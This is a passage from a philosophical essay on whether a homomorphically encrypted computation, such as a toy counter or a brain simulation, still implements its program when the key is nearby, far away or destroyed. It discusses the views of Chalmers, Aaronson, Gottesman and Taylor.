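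Compactness, however, limits the work of decrypting one result, while the mapping account concerns every state along the way. Reading out a million states of the counter takes two million decryptions, which is more work than running the counter on paper. If we counted the total work the map requires over a whole run, decryption would look as bad as the tally.

But the total work of decoding also grows with the length of the run when nothing is encrypted. Someone with a voltmeter needs two million readings to follow the two wires of the ordinary counter for a million ticks. A fairer measure is the work needed to decode one state, chosen at random, without decoding the ones before it. This is two voltage readings for the plain counter and two divisions for the encrypted one, however late in the run the state occurs, provided that the server keeps its ciphertexts short and their noise low. For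 the tally, the work increases with every tick. A stricter rule could require that decoding a state take less work than computing the next one. The encrypted counter would fail, since dividing by 101 is harder than flipping a bit. But the result would then depend on how simple the program's steps are, which seems a poor basis for deciding whether a machine runs it.

### Changed inputs and replayed recordings

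Chalmers requires a system to make the right transition from every state, however it got there. The encrypted counter does this. If someone replaces the server's two numbers at any tick with 714 and 510, which encrypt a count of 3, the next round of additions gives 1,224 and 511. Both have even remainders, so the count goes to 0, as it should. Gentry's definition of correctness includes this requirement, because the equation must hold for all keys and all valid ciphertexts, not just those that occur in one run.

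We have to restrict the map to valid ciphertexts, meaning those with little enough noise, much as we leave out voltages halfway between low and high in an ordinary circuit. Decryption assigns a bit to any whole number, since every whole number has a remainder when divided by 101, but with too much noise, adding ciphertexts may not match XOR on their bits. For example, 605 leaves 100, which reads as 0, and 510 leaves 5, which reads as 1. They add up to 1,115, which leaves 4 and reads as 0, although 0 XOR 1 is 1.

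Now suppose someone records the ciphertexts in the table and plays them back on a machine that does no arithmetic. The card-holder decrypts the recording with the same map and finds the counts 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1. The map takes no more computation than before, and the decoder does no counting. The complexity limits therefore don't rule out this case, since the work went into making the recording. The counterfactual test does, because the player's output doesn't depend on what came before. If someone overwrites the numbers at tick 1 with 714 and 510, the player still produces 1,427 and 512 at tick 2. A reader who thinks, contrary to Chalmers, that a trace is enough for running a computation would have to say that the player implements the counter too. Bishop shows how easy it is to obtain traces, and encryption doesn't make it harder.

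The ciphertexts alone would not show whether the machine computed them or replayed a recording. Halevi observes that there is typically no way to tell whether a ciphertext came from a computation or is a fresh encryption of the same value. One has to test the machine by encrypting a new input and decrypting the answer. A recording that covered every possible input would hardly be practical, because it would need an entry for every possible ciphertext of each message. Brakerski notes that in a semantically secure scheme, the number of ciphertexts per message grows faster than any polynomial in the key length.

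### What two encryptions of the same bit have in common

The toy case also meets Chalmers's other requirement, that each component of the computational state have its own physical region. One register holds the high bit's ciphertext and another holds the low bit's, and every combination of values leads to the right transition. The encrypted counter does better here than the twisted-ring counter, which spread its low bit over both wires. Its transitions also have the uniform mechanism that Chalmers suggested a full theory would require, since the same adder handles every pair of ciphertexts. In encrypted language models, however, CKKS mixes the numbers in a ciphertext together, so no part of the ciphertext corresponds to just one number, and we need Chalmers's two-stage definition.

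Godfrey-Smith's demand that groupings be constrained is more of a problem if we take it to mean that the grouped states must be physically alike. Written in binary on ten wires, 406 and 711 differ on five wires, but both encrypt 0. The numbers 510 and 511 differ on only one wire, but encrypt 1 and 0 respectively.

A larger key would not help. If a quick measurement could detect that encryptions of 0 resembled each other more than they resembled encryptions of 1, an attacker could use it to win the game that defines semantic security. So if "alike" means alike by any efficient test that doesn't use the key, no secure encryption scheme meets the requirement, with or without a card beside the server.

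It would also rule out some ordinary memory, though not an error-correcting memory that keeps three copies of each bit, since 000, 001, 010 and 100 all stand for 0 and are all mostly zeros. Other error-correcting codes blend each data bit into many stored bits, so that no wire or small group of wires carries it. Compression has a similar effect. If a memory stores a long string as the lengths of its runs of equal bits, the value of the 500th bit depends on many of those lengths, and two states with the same 500th bit may have little else in common. We don't usually think that a program stops running when its computer compresses some of the data.

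One could relax the requirement and count states as alike if they look alike after a short calculation. The compressed memory would then qualify, because decompressing it is a short calculation. But so would the encrypted machine, because decrypting with the card is also a short calculation. To reject only the encrypted machine, we would need a reason to allow the calculation to use the decompression rules but not the key, and it is hard to see what that reason would be when both are available.

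Schiller's swapping test gives a clearer result because it depends on what the states do. If we replace 406 with 711 at the start of the run, the next high-bit ciphertext is 1,221 instead of 916. It leaves a remainder of 9, so it still decrypts to 1, and the count continues as before. Schiller forbids adjusting the input and output devices after the swap, and no adjustment is needed here because the same card decrypts both numbers. With Godfrey-Smith's bucket, someone would have to rebuild the sorting device. A swap can fail if it adds too much noise, as 605 would, but a server that bootstraps before each operation accepts any ciphertext that still decrypts correctly. So a reasonable version of Godfrey-Smith's constraint can allow the encrypted counter, as long as the constraint is not about surface resemblance and the decryption device counts as part of the system.

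### Source program or circuit

The counter has no branches, so there was no doubt about which algorithm the server was meant to run. Most programs do have branches, and the programmer has to turn such a program into a fixed circuit before encrypting anything. Brakerski notes formally that the evaluation procedure needs a particular representation of a mathematical function as its input, usually a Boolean circuit, and not just the function itself. The choice of representation affects how long evaluation takes.

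The safest answer is that the server implements the circuit, since each gate's output ciphertext decrypts to what that gate would have produced in plaintext. Whether the server also implements the source program depends on how the programmer built the circuit. A server running the circuit that tests 91 against every divisor up to 15 does not. But the programmer could instead have written a circuit that imitates a small processor, with one encrypted register for the current divisor and another for the current line of the program. The divisor register would then decrypt to 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7 and so on, because the imitated processor stops at the first divisor that works while the circuit keeps repeating the same steps.

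In this second version, a map restricted to those registers yields every state of the source program, in order, followed by some idling. It ignores the results that the circuit computes for untaken branches and multiplies by an encrypted 0. This seems acceptable, since all implementation maps ignore something and Chalmers already allows one system to implement two computations at once. The running time is not preserved, however, because the encrypted machine takes as long on 91 as on a prime. If efficiency is part of an algorithm's identity, the server implements only the circuit.

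Decrypting the answer would not show which circuit the server ran. Some schemes have function privacy, meaning that even the owner of the secret key learns nothing about f from the result except f(x). Brakerski reports that any compact fully homomorphic scheme can be converted into one with function privacy. To find out which algorithm the server ran, the card-holder would have to look at the intermediate ciphertexts or at the list of operations, which homomorphic encryption does not hide.

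### The comparison with a virtual machine

In 2025, AI researcher Jessica Taylor discussed the case of a nearby key in the seventh step of an argument about encrypted minds, crediting the original thought experiment to Aaronson. The step assumes that an ordinary computer running a program, such as a brain emulation, can be conscious. Taylor argues that it would still be conscious if someone encrypted the program and kept the key nearby. With the key available, the encryption hides nothing in practice and acts as a layer of virtualization, like a virtual machine, which is a program that imitates a computer so that other programs can run on it. Anyone who thinks a digital computer can be conscious must accept some layers of this kind, and so has no obvious reason to reject this one.

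The comparison rests on the idea that you can't get something from nothing. Taylor imagines a company that uses brain emulations as workers and encrypts them, hoping to get the work done without anyone experiencing it. The emulations might write papers about consciousness, which the company would decrypt and read. She doubts that these papers could be produced without any consciousness. She also argues that if we knew encrypted computations were never conscious, we would know that we were not living in an encrypted simulation, which would be a surprising thing to know.

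The emulations' useful work is weaker evidence of implementation than it looks, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. Taylor mentions that the decrypted output might include the emulation's whole sequence of states. That would be better evidence, but a replayed recording could also produce that sequence. The argument that the server implements the emulation requires both that the states decrypt correctly at each step and that they would have done so for other inputs.

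The comparison with a virtual machine holds up well on these points, but a virtual machine constantly uses its own translation tables to find the imitated computer's data, and it stops if someone deletes them. The encrypted server never uses the card. It works from the public evaluation key, and the secret key is needed only to read the result. One could take this as a sign that the translation belongs to the reader and not to the machine. But it also means that the secret key cannot be doing any of the computing, and the main worry about generous maps was that the map would be doing it.

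Taylor calls the position that rejects this step "picky quasi-functionalism". Its holder accepts that different kinds of hardware, including digital computers, can support the same mind, but denies that an encrypted program can, even when the key is at hand. Someone could take the same position on implementation alone, without making any claim about minds. It is difficult to find a rule that excludes these encrypted programs but still allows ordinary ones.

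One might require the computation to belong to the machine itself. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) takes roughly this position, claiming that any computational property relevant to consciousness must be intrinsic to the physical system. Encryption does not obviously fail this test. The number in the register, 510, leaves an odd remainder when divided by 101, whatever anyone has written on the card. The reader also can't pick just any key. With 103 as the key, the first two rows of the table would decrypt to 2 and then 1, which breaks the counter's rule.

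A more promising rule for the picky quasi-functionalist is that a program's variables must be able to control what the machine does next. An ordinary program's variables do this wherever it branches, but an encrypted program's never do. This difference does not depend on where the key is. However, most unencrypted neural networks also perform the same operations on every input, so the rule would exclude an ordinary language model along with the encrypted one. Counting the effect of one number on the next as control would include the ordinary model, but it would also include the encrypted one, because encrypted numbers have that effect too.

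## An encrypted brain simulation whose key is far away or destroyed

If the decryption key is kept beside the server, anyone can use it to check whether the server is running the original program. Aaronson's 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* presents a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker in which the key is out of reach. Someone runs a homomorphically encrypted simulation of your brain and hides the only copy of the key in another galaxy. To everyone in this galaxy, the computer seems to turn meaningless strings into other meaningless strings. Does it still produce your consciousness?

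Aaronson's 2022 paper *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* described more exactly how the computation would look to an observer. Nobody in this galaxy can distinguish the program's state at any one moment from random bits in polynomial time. But an observer who watches for longer can check that each new number follows from earlier ones by the listed additions and multiplications, which would not be true of random strings. She can also read the circuit and recognize a brain simulator, since homomorphic encryption hides the data but not the program. She cannot tell whether the simulator started from a brain scan or a file of zeros.

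The puzzle needs homomorphic encryption because, as Aaronson explained to a reader, a program and its data encrypted under an ordinary scheme would not interact. In Drucker's case the server is computing, and although he asked about consciousness, we can also ask whether the server still runs the brain simulation when nobody within reach can decrypt its states.

### Moving the key, then deleting it

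The seventh step of Taylor's argument about encrypted minds dealt with the nearby key, and the argument reaches Drucker's case two steps later. In the eighth step, someone moves the key one centimeter further from the server. Taylor assumes that this doesn't change whether the simulation is conscious, and repeats the move until the key is a light-year away. She stops there so that someone could still, in principle, fetch it.

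Taylor's reason is again that you can't get something from nothing. If distance mattered, the owner could send the key away, let the server finish, then bring the key back and decrypt the results of a conscious computation, even though nobody had been conscious while it ran. She sees two ways to reject the step. Either consciousness stops at one particular centimeter (and starts again if someone moves the key back), or it fades gradually with distance while the simulation's behavior stays the same.

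The server never uses the secret key, so its arithmetic is the same whether the card holding the key is on the shelf or in Andromeda. If the scheme is compact and the function is hard to compute, the server has done nearly all of the computation before anyone uses the key. This argument about implementation doesn't require moving the key away in small steps. Arguments by small steps are often unreliable, since the same method could show that a heap of sand remains a heap as its grains are removed one by one.

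In Taylor's ninth step, someone destroys the distant key. She uses locality to question whether a person's consciousness could depend directly on something a light-year away that the person has no means of observing. If it did, and the difference showed in the person's behavior, someone could use it to signal faster than light. If the difference didn't show, it would be as puzzling as a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. She also asks what would happen if someone later guessed the key. It seems odd that consciousness would stop when the key is destroyed and resume when someone guesses it.

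Guessing a key takes work, so the complaint about getting something from nothing is weaker here. Taylor answers that the guessing has nothing in common with the original computation. This is easier to show for implementation than for consciousness. Someone who tries every possible key does the same calculations and finds the same key whether the server has been simulating a brain or running a two-bit counter, so the brain's steps can't have taken place in the search.

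Taylor says that anyone who rejects the ninth step must treat consciousness as a non-local property, which distant events can affect without making any physical difference to the server. The mental facts would then be determined by the physical state of the whole universe, but not by that of the server alone. Taylor concludes that a mind can exist with no key anywhere, and uses this conclusion to set up a three-way choice about how mind, physics and reality are related.

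Physics allows some kinds of dependence on distant events. When a sailor dies at sea, his wife on shore becomes a widow at once, and no signal has to reach her. So the locality premise needs a reason to think that whether a system runs a program doesn't depend on distant events in this way. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* gives one for consciousness, by requiring a system to realize the relevant organization in its own physical dynamics. Burning the card a light-year away doesn't change the server's dynamics. This requirement supports Taylor's ninth step but not her seventh, because someone could accept it and still deny that the server ever had the right organization, even with the card beside it.

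Some computations do spread over two places. Suppose we split each bit of the two-bit counter into two random bits whose XOR is the original, and put one half in each galaxy. A count of 1, which is 01 in binary, might become 10 here and 11 there. At each tick, each machine replaces its high bit with the XOR of its own two bits, and the machine here also flips its low bit. After one tick the halves are 11 and 01, which combine to 10, a count of 2. After another they are 00 and 11, which combine to 11, a count of 3. The machines never communicate, but their combined bits always give the correct count. If someone destroys the distant machine, the bits here are consistent with every possible count, and no amount of computing could narrow it down.

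On Drucker's server, by contrast, the ciphertexts and public keys leave only one possible plaintext, so what is in the room already fixes the state of the simulation. A commenter in *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Aaronson's talk, gives a reason to think the public key is essential to this. If a server could continue a simulation indefinitely without the public key, one run might decrypt under each of 2ᴺ different keys to a different valid history, and someone could get 2ᴺ simulations by doing the work of one. The commenter takes this as a sign that no such scheme exists, which is plausible but not a proof. The public information that ties the run to one secret key is on the server, so it survives when the secret key is destroyed.

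Another commenter in the thread imagines a company whose staff carry the keys to encrypted workers. Two workers, Alice and Charlie, have the same architecture and are working on the same problem. Bob gets water on Alice's key and can no longer read her output, but Charlie's key still works and shows that Charlie is reasoning normally. The commenter concludes that Alice has lost only the ability to prove that she is conscious. We could make the same comparison for implementation, using two servers that evaluate one circuit under different keys. If one key were lost, decrypting the other server's states at every step would be good evidence about the server that can't be decrypted, because the same correctness equation covers both.

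### Reaching one's own states without the key

In 2017 Jason Resch asked an online mailing list a series of questions about encrypted brains. He imagined a function that takes the state of a brain and returns its state a moment later. In his scenario, Resch gives another person an encrypted file of his brain. That person evaluates the function on it homomorphically for a year's worth of steps, and Resch decrypts the result to get his brain as it would be a year later.

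Resch asked whether the final decryption is needed for consciousness, whether it would help to decrypt after every step, and whether skipping some of those decryptions would change what the simulated mind experiences. He also asked what happens if someone deletes the key before the run begins. If the encrypted run is conscious, how could the mind access its own mental states without the key? If it isn't, the simulation seems to be a zombie, at least until someone decrypts it.

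The final decryption can hardly be necessary for implementation. If it were, whether the server was running the simulation in March would depend on what Resch did in December, when the year was over. Decrypting after every step doesn't help to implement the simulation either. It produces a readable list of brain states, but each entry is decrypted from a ciphertext rather than computed from the previous entry, so altering one entry would not change the next. The list is only a trace, like the replayed recording of the counter, and skipping some of the decryptions leaves gaps in it.

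Resch's question about how a mind accesses its own states is harder to dismiss. One reply he received was that people can't decrypt their own brains. We are not aware of our neurons and couldn't match them to our thoughts if we were, so it is unclear why a further layer of code should matter. Running a program doesn't involve looking up the code in which the machine stores the program's states. An ordinary counter has no part that looks up the rule "high voltage means 1"; one voltage affects another. In the encrypted counter, the high bit has to depend on the low bit, and the server makes it do so by adding 510 to 406, which doesn't require decrypting either number.

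The same goes for a program that examines itself. Suppose we add a third register to the counter that holds 1 whenever the count is 3. The server multiplies the two ciphertexts and stores the product. At a count of 3 in the earlier run, these were 1,427 and 512, with remainders of 13 and 7, so the product has a remainder of 91 and decrypts to 1. The third register now contains an encrypted record of a fact about the count. Later steps can use this record, and everything that uses it will also be encrypted.

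The reply removes one objection by showing that the missing key doesn't stop one part of the program from affecting another. It doesn't establish that the program has the states. If never needing the code were enough for that, Putnam's rock would have them too, because it doesn't use Putnam's table either. Whether the effects within the program amount to the right computation depends on the commuting condition and on the limits we place on maps.

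Some programs, such as debugging tools that display raw memory, do read their own stored code, and an encrypted program can too. Suppose a camera points at the server's memory and sends its pictures, encrypted, into the brain simulation. The simulated person sees rows of random-looking digits and needs the secret key to decrypt them. In a scheme that bootstraps under a single key, the evaluation key already contains an encrypted copy of the secret key, which bootstrapping uses to run the decryption calculation under encryption. If the programmer passes this copy to the simulation as data, the simulated person can do the same calculation by hand and arrive at a description of his own neurons.

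A key may be missing from the outside world but still available inside the encryption. The post *cryptographic life how to transcend in a sub lightspeed* imagines an artificial intelligence that lives among the inhabitants of a planet and alone knows its private key. The inhabitants run its computation but can't usefully tamper with it. Resch's mind without a key is one version of the case. In practice, destroying the owner's copy of the key would not remove the encrypted copy that the server needs to continue the computation.

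### Four meanings of "no simple map exists"

A critic might say that, once the key is gone, no simple map leads from the server's physical states to the states of a brain. This could mean several things, some of them false. To compare them, suppose the owner generated all the keys from one random seed of n = 128 bits.

If "simple" means short and fast to compute, a simple map exists. It is the decryption procedure with the seed written into it, which adds only 128 bits to its length. Burning the card doesn't affect this map, because the map is a mathematical function. "Divide by 101 and see whether the remainder is odd" describes a function whether or not anyone has written down the number 101. People in this galaxy can know that such a map exists, because the correctness equation holds for every key, the circuit is readable and anyone can recheck the server's arithmetic. If the starting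 ciphertexts were valid, they can establish that the server is running a brain simulator, but not what state the simulated brain is in.

If we judge a map only by its length, we can use one that doesn't contain the key. This map tries every seed in turn, generates the keys from each, and decrypts once the evaluation key matches the one on the server. The loop and the comparison take a fixed amount of code, so for long enough seeds this program is shorter than the map with the seed written in. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds, and a computer that tested 10¹⁸ of them per second would need around ten trillion years to try them all.

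The critic's claim is strongest if it is about finding the map. Under the usual cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find a working map from the server alone. Like any limit on computing time, this claim has to cover keys of increasing length, because for any single server there is a fast program that already contains the right map and prints it, though nobody knows how to tell that program from the others.

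A fourth meaning combines length and time in a single cost, following a measure introduced by the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

cost = length in bits + log₂(running time in steps).

On this measure, doubling the running time counts the same as adding one bit to the program. The map with the seed written in uses 128 bits to store it. The search program doesn't store the seed, but it multiplies the running time by up to 2¹²⁸, which counts the same as adding 128 bits. Apart from small differences in the rest of the code, the two maps get the same score.

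One could use such a score to give each computation a weight that halves with every extra bit. A commenter in the LessWrong thread suggests something similar using length alone. On this proposal, an encrypted mind is conscious, but its "measure", roughly how much it counts, falls exponentially with the size of the key. For a 128-bit seed the factor is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so it would take more than 10³⁸ encrypted simulations to match the weight of one unencrypted simulation.

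Specifying a 128-bit key takes less information than locating a computer. Singling out one atom among the roughly 10⁸⁰ in the observable universe takes about 266 bits, more than twice as many as the key. Even a one-kilogram computer, with something like 10²⁵ atoms, takes about 183 bits to pick out from all the other kilograms of matter. If a criterion allows us to point at a computer at all, it can't reject the encrypted brain just because 128 bits is too many. But locating the computer takes the same number of bits with or without encryption, so those bits cancel when we compare the two simulations, and the encrypted one still has only 3 × 10⁻³⁹ times the weight of the other.

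The combined cost also gives a version of the gradual fading that Taylor mentions, if the map can refer to objects outside the server. When the card is nearby, the map can replace the seed with an instruction to read the card. Specifying a spot ten centimeters across takes about 12 bits within a meter of the server and about 171 within a light-year. Beyond a little under three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, writing the 128-bit seed into the map takes fewer bits than locating the card. Inside that radius, moving the card away gradually increases the number of bits needed, and destroying it raises the number to 128. Outside it, destroying the card doesn't change the number. These figures are rough, but they show that fading with distance is a coherent idea. However, the fading reflects how hard the states are to locate and describe, and the server's arithmetic doesn't change.

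A worse defect of adding the logarithm of time is that it gives too small a penalty to a map that does the computing itself. Suppose the machine that only adds tally marks also holds an unencrypted scan of Resch's brain. A map could run the whole simulation from the scan. At 10¹⁸ operations per second, a simulated year takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the base-2 logarithm of that is only 85. The tally machine would therefore get a smaller penalty than the encrypted server, which gets 128 bits even though it runs the simulation itself. A criterion of this kind still needs a separate limit on the time for decoding a single state.

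The table gives the result for several criteria, assuming that the server makes the right transitions from every valid state.

| What the criterion requires | Key on a card beside the server | Key destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Any map that satisfies the commuting condition | Implements | Implements |
| A short, fast map, which may contain the key | Implements | Implements |
| A short map, however slow | Implements | Implements |
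| A fast map that someone could efficiently find from the machine | Implements only if the card counts as part of the machine | Does not implement |
| Low length plus logarithm of time | Extra cost of about 12 bits | Extra cost of about 128 bits |
| Schiller's swapping test | Implements if the decryption device counts as part of the system | Does not implement |

The mapping account without limits and Chalmers's counterfactual conditions both correspond to the top row. Most complexity-bounded criteria could fall in any of the next four rows, depending on details that their proponents don't always give. Aaronson asks whether a waterfall makes a chess move easier to find. If we ask the same about the server on behalf of someone in this galaxy, his question seems closest to the row about finding a map, because the server doesn't help a person who can't read its answer. Infra-Bayesian physicalism,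 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of how an agent reasons about which computations the universe runs, also makes the result depend on what an agent without the key can predict.

Schiller's test also gives a different result here, but for a different reason. The encrypted counter passed only because a device decrypted the results. Without such a device, the server outputs only ciphertexts, and a swap changes them, so the simulation fails. It could pass if the test compared what the ciphertexts would decrypt to, but that comparison would again rely on the map that contains the key.

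Neuroscientists use a more practical standard, which *Representation biases* adopts for its analysis. A pattern of activity represents something if we can reliably decode it and if changing it alters the system's behavior as expected. After the key is destroyed, the encrypted counter meets only the second condition. In the toy scheme, 10,102 is a published encryption of 0, so anyone can add 1 to it and write the result, an encryption of 1, into a register. The server's later sums will change as they should, but nobody can decode them to confirm it.

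The criteria whose result changes when the key is destroyed all treat a decoder, or a person who wants to decode, as part of what makes the server run the program. This is a sensible way to judge whether an encrypted computation is useful to us, but it is awkward as an account of what the server is doing. The security of these schemes is unproven. If a mathematician found a fast way to break one, then by the criterion about finding a map, every server that had ever used the scheme would have implemented its program all along, although nothing about those servers would be different.

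### Aaronson's arrow-of-time condition

Aaronson responds to Drucker's question by exploring a further condition on consciousness rather than looking for the right kind of map. He presents the condition as a speculation that would settle many puzzles if it were true. Under this condition, a conscious system has to participate fully in the arrow of time, continually and irreversibly amplifying microscopic fluctuations into stable, large-scale records. The underlying process is decoherence, in which quantum alternatives can no longer interfere with each other as information about them spreads into the surroundings.

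A Geiger counter also amplifies microscopic events. To exclude it, Aaronson adds that the system must lack what he calls a clean digital abstraction layer. Such a layer is a description that an outsider could obtain without destroying the system, and that predicts the system's behavior very accurately while treating any quantum uncertainty as ordinary random noise. Geiger counters and digital computers have such a layer. He thinks it is an open question whether brains do. If they don't, it may be physically impossible to copy a person exactly.

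Aaronson says only that the encrypted-brain scenario "might no longer work", because we can't assume that the fluctuations being amplified are themselves encrypted. They are in the clear, so they leak information. Suppose a device next to the server turns thermal noise into voltages, which the server encrypts and feeds to the simulation. Anyone could read the voltages before they were encrypted and learn some of the simulated brain's inputs, but not its thoughts, because a semantically secure scheme protects other messages even from an attacker who chose some of the plaintexts. The talk gives a reason to doubt that a system could meet the condition while everything relevant to its mind stayed encrypted, but it doesn't show that the encryption would fail.

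Under Aaronson's condition, the simulation on the server Drucker describes isn't conscious, because the server is a digital computer with a clean abstraction layer. Aaronson also says that a brain simulation isn't conscious if the whole population of the Earth carries it out by passing slips of paper. The location of the key is irrelevant, since the simulation wouldn't be conscious on the same computer without encryption either. The condition doesn't help settle whether an encrypted computation implements the original algorithm. A machine could implement a brain simulation perfectly and still fail the condition, because the clean digital layer that makes it easy to say which program a computer is running is also what the condition rules out.

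Anyone who adopts this view loses part of Taylor's case for the ninth step. Aaronson accepts that, to be certain whether a system met the condition, we might have to check billions of years later whether its records really were irreversible. A commenter in the LessWrong thread describes a simulated person, Alice, who sheds heat into a simulated room. Later, a quantum coin toss decides whether the heat escapes into space or the operators run everything backward to its initial state. Alice's history up to the toss is the same in both cases, so the commenter finds it absurd that she should have been conscious in only one of them, and proposes that local irreversibility is enough. Aaronson replied to a similar example that if the operators could have reversed the run, this is already a clue that there was no consciousness, whether or not they did. On that answer, Alice's consciousness doesn't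 depend on the coin, but it still depends on what equipment surrounds her and what it could do.

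## What an observer inside the encryption would know

Drucker's thought experiment puts us outside the encryption, looking at a server we can't read. Aaronson's 2022 piece returns to it and also describes a scenario from the physicist Daniel Gottesman that puts someone inside the encryption. Alice wants to read some homomorphically encrypted emails. She has the public key but not the secret key, so as far as anyone knows, decrypting them would take her exponential time. Instead, she scans her brain into a computer, destroying the original, and encrypts the brain simulation under the same public key as the emails. The computer then carries out the homomorphic operations that simulate her reading them. If the simulation is still Alice, she now sees the emails unencrypted, after a feasible amount of time and without the secret key.

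### Easy to enter, hard to leave

Suppose the message is one bit, which the sender encrypted as 714 in the toy scheme with the secret key 101. The simulated Alice has one blank memory bit. The public information includes 10,102, an encryption of 0, so the computer uses that number for the blank bit. To simulate her reading the message, it adds the two ciphertexts and gets 10,816. Dividing this by 101 leaves a remainder of 9, which is odd, so her memory now holds 1, the bit the sender wrote. The computer did one addition and never used the key. A real brain simulation would need vastly more operations, but they would all be of this kind.

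To get the answer out, someone would have to tell from 10,816 whether the memory bit is 0 or 1, which is no easier than telling what 714 encrypts. Alice can't help from inside, because the computer runs the same circuit for every input. If she decided to shout or stop working when the message is a 1, only the contents of ciphertexts would change. If she could somehow make the computer's fan run faster, an attacker could win the game that defines semantic security by submitting the messages 0 and 1, running an encrypted Alice on the challenger's ciphertext and listening to the fan. When a reader suggested signalling through the timing of the computation, Aaronson replied that if this worked, the scheme would be insecure.

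Alice can come back only if someone kept a copy of her brain scan and runs it unencrypted. That Alice would never have read the emails, so she wouldn't know the answer.

People outside the encryption have the scan and the circuit, so until the message arrives, they can run the same simulation in plaintext and follow the encrypted Alice's thoughts exactly. If the message is one bit long, they can then run two simulations, one in which she reads a 0 and one in which she reads a 1. One of them matches the encrypted Alice, but they can't tell which. For a 1,000-bit message, they would need about 10³⁰¹ simulations to cover the possibilities.

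### A thesis about physics

The scenario bears on the Quantum Extended Church–Turing Thesis, which holds that a standard quantum computer, given the right data, can calculate the observable results of any physics experiment with at most a polynomial slowdown compared with running the experiment. An older version of the thesis, about classical computers, is probably false, because a quantum computer can factor large numbers efficiently using Shor's algorithm and nobody knows a classical method that does. A physical process that solved problems infeasible for quantum computers would refute the quantum version in the same way.

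The physicist Leonard Susskind had described what looked like such a process. In the theory he was using, a universe with gravity has an equivalent description, without gravity, on its boundary. Translating what is inside a black hole from one description to the other seems to be exponentially hard. An observer could upload herself into a quantum computer that simulates the boundary description, enter the simulated universe and fall into its black hole. She would then see what nobody could feasibly calculate from the boundary description. As with the emails, she could get in easily but would need exponential time to get out with the answer.

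Aaronson treats Gottesman's scenario as a *reductio ad absurdum* of the view that Susskind's refutes the thesis, though he notes that Gottesman didn't call it one. The computer that runs the encrypted Alice is an ordinary classical machine doing a feasible number of additions and multiplications, so a quantum computer could easily simulate it. It would be absurd if such a machine refuted a claim about the limits of physics just because of whom it was simulating. And if we don't accept the refutation here, we have no better reason to accept it for the simulated black hole. Susskind replied that he agreed with Gottesman: correctly formulated, the thesis survives. (The analogy is imperfect, since Aaronson can't think of anything in the black-hole case that corresponds to a decryption key.)

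Reading encrypted emails can be a hard problem even though the sender already knew what they said. Similarly, whoever multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product, but a machine that recovered them would still have solved a hard problem. Alice gains little, though, because her encrypted brain goes through the same steps as an unencrypted one. It is no better at factoring numbers or finding proofs, and only gets access to data encrypted under one particular key.

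### Who has read the emails

According to Aaronson, the dispute is about which physical systems count as instantiating Alice, not about any new physical phenomenon. He compares her to someone shopping for a laptop, who wouldn't mind a black hole inside it if it gave her the answers she wanted. But she would mind if using it killed her or trapped her in a simulation she could leave only by forgetting the output.

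Several readers asked why the scenario needs a person, since a simulated Mars rover could also record the message. Aaronson replied that nobody would be tempted to say that a rover had violated the thesis. He also thinks a problem shouldn't count as solved just because some agent somewhere sees the answer. A quantum computer could prepare a superposition of every possible solution to a puzzle, with an agent looking at each one, and the agent in the branch with the right solution would see it. So the person who chose the problem has to see the answer, and we need to know what would count as that person.

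This conflates whether the computer implements a brain simulation that reads the message with whether the simulated reader is the Alice who wanted to know. If the scan had left Alice alive, she still wouldn't know what the message said, though the computer would do exactly the same additions. Her survival may affect who the simulated reader is, but it can't affect what the computer implements.

One reader, Zeb, doubted that Alice could get inside the encryption. It is easier to believe that a person survives uploading if a computer replaces her neurons one by one, but Zeb argued that an encrypted neuron couldn't communicate with the rest of her brain. Ordinary neurons could still send signals to encrypted ones, since anyone with the public key can encrypt a signal. Only signals in the other direction need the secret key. Aaronson suggested keeping that key until every neuron is encrypted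 and then throwing it away. Zeb fairly replied that Alice could just read the emails while she had the key, but the scenario still works if they arrive after she has thrown it away.

The physicist Matt Leifer asked what would happen if everyone who wanted to know what the emails said entered the encryption, where Alice could tell them. Aaronson thought the answer might depend on whether there is any consciousness inside. In the same discussion, Kosoy used infra-Bayesian physicalism to argue that an Alice without the key would experience nothing there. Gottesman replied that the thesis would still hold even if everyone entered. Learning what a message says normally amounts to decrypting it, but the people inside would have learned the contents without solving the hard problem of decryption.

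Gottesman's distinction seems right. In computer science, to decrypt is to take a ciphertext as input and output the plaintext, and the computer outputs only ciphertexts, however many people are in it. The encrypted people also haven't gained any general power to break codes. If one of them encrypts a message under a fresh key, her neighbors can't read it unless they encrypt themselves a second time.

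### Taylor's three options

In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), Taylor, posting as jessicata, argues that an encrypted mind can exist with no key anywhere. In her tenth step, she says this mind would know the contents of its own experience, which might include the secret key or the solution to a hard mathematical problem. She argues that someone who knew the complete present physical state of the universe could not work these things out in polynomial time, even with a quantum computer.

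Taylor assumes that a mind's states can depend directly on the present and the recent past at most, so they could not depend directly on someone having generated the key long before. She adds that the starting ciphertexts could in principle have arisen by chance, with no original key.

Let h be the function that takes the physical state of the universe to the mental states in it. Taylor assumes that h exists, which means that the physical facts settle the mental ones. Her tenth step implies that no quantum computer can compute h efficiently. But there may be more to reality than physics, as there would be if our universe were a simulation. So let g be the function that takes the full state of reality, whatever that includes, to the same mental states. Her eleventh step asks how hard g is to compute, and gives three options:

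- Mind exceeds reality. Even someone who knew everything about reality, and had all the computing power it offers, could not compute g efficiently.
- Reality computes more than physics. Whatever underlies our universe can compute g efficiently, but no computer inside our universe can. We would be in a similar position to creatures in Conway's Game of Life, a simulated world of cells on a grid, if they encrypted their messages with RSA and we read them with a quantum computer.
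- Reality contains more information than physics. A quantum computer could compute g efficiently, because the full state of reality includes facts that the physical state leaves out.

The toy scheme illustrates the option on which reality contains more information than the physical state. Suppose the full state of reality is the pair 10,816 and 101, while the physical state contains only the ciphertext 10,816 and the public information. To compute g, we divide 10,816 by 101 and find that the remainder is odd. To compute h, we have to get the same answer without 101, which is infeasible with numbers as large as those in a real scheme.

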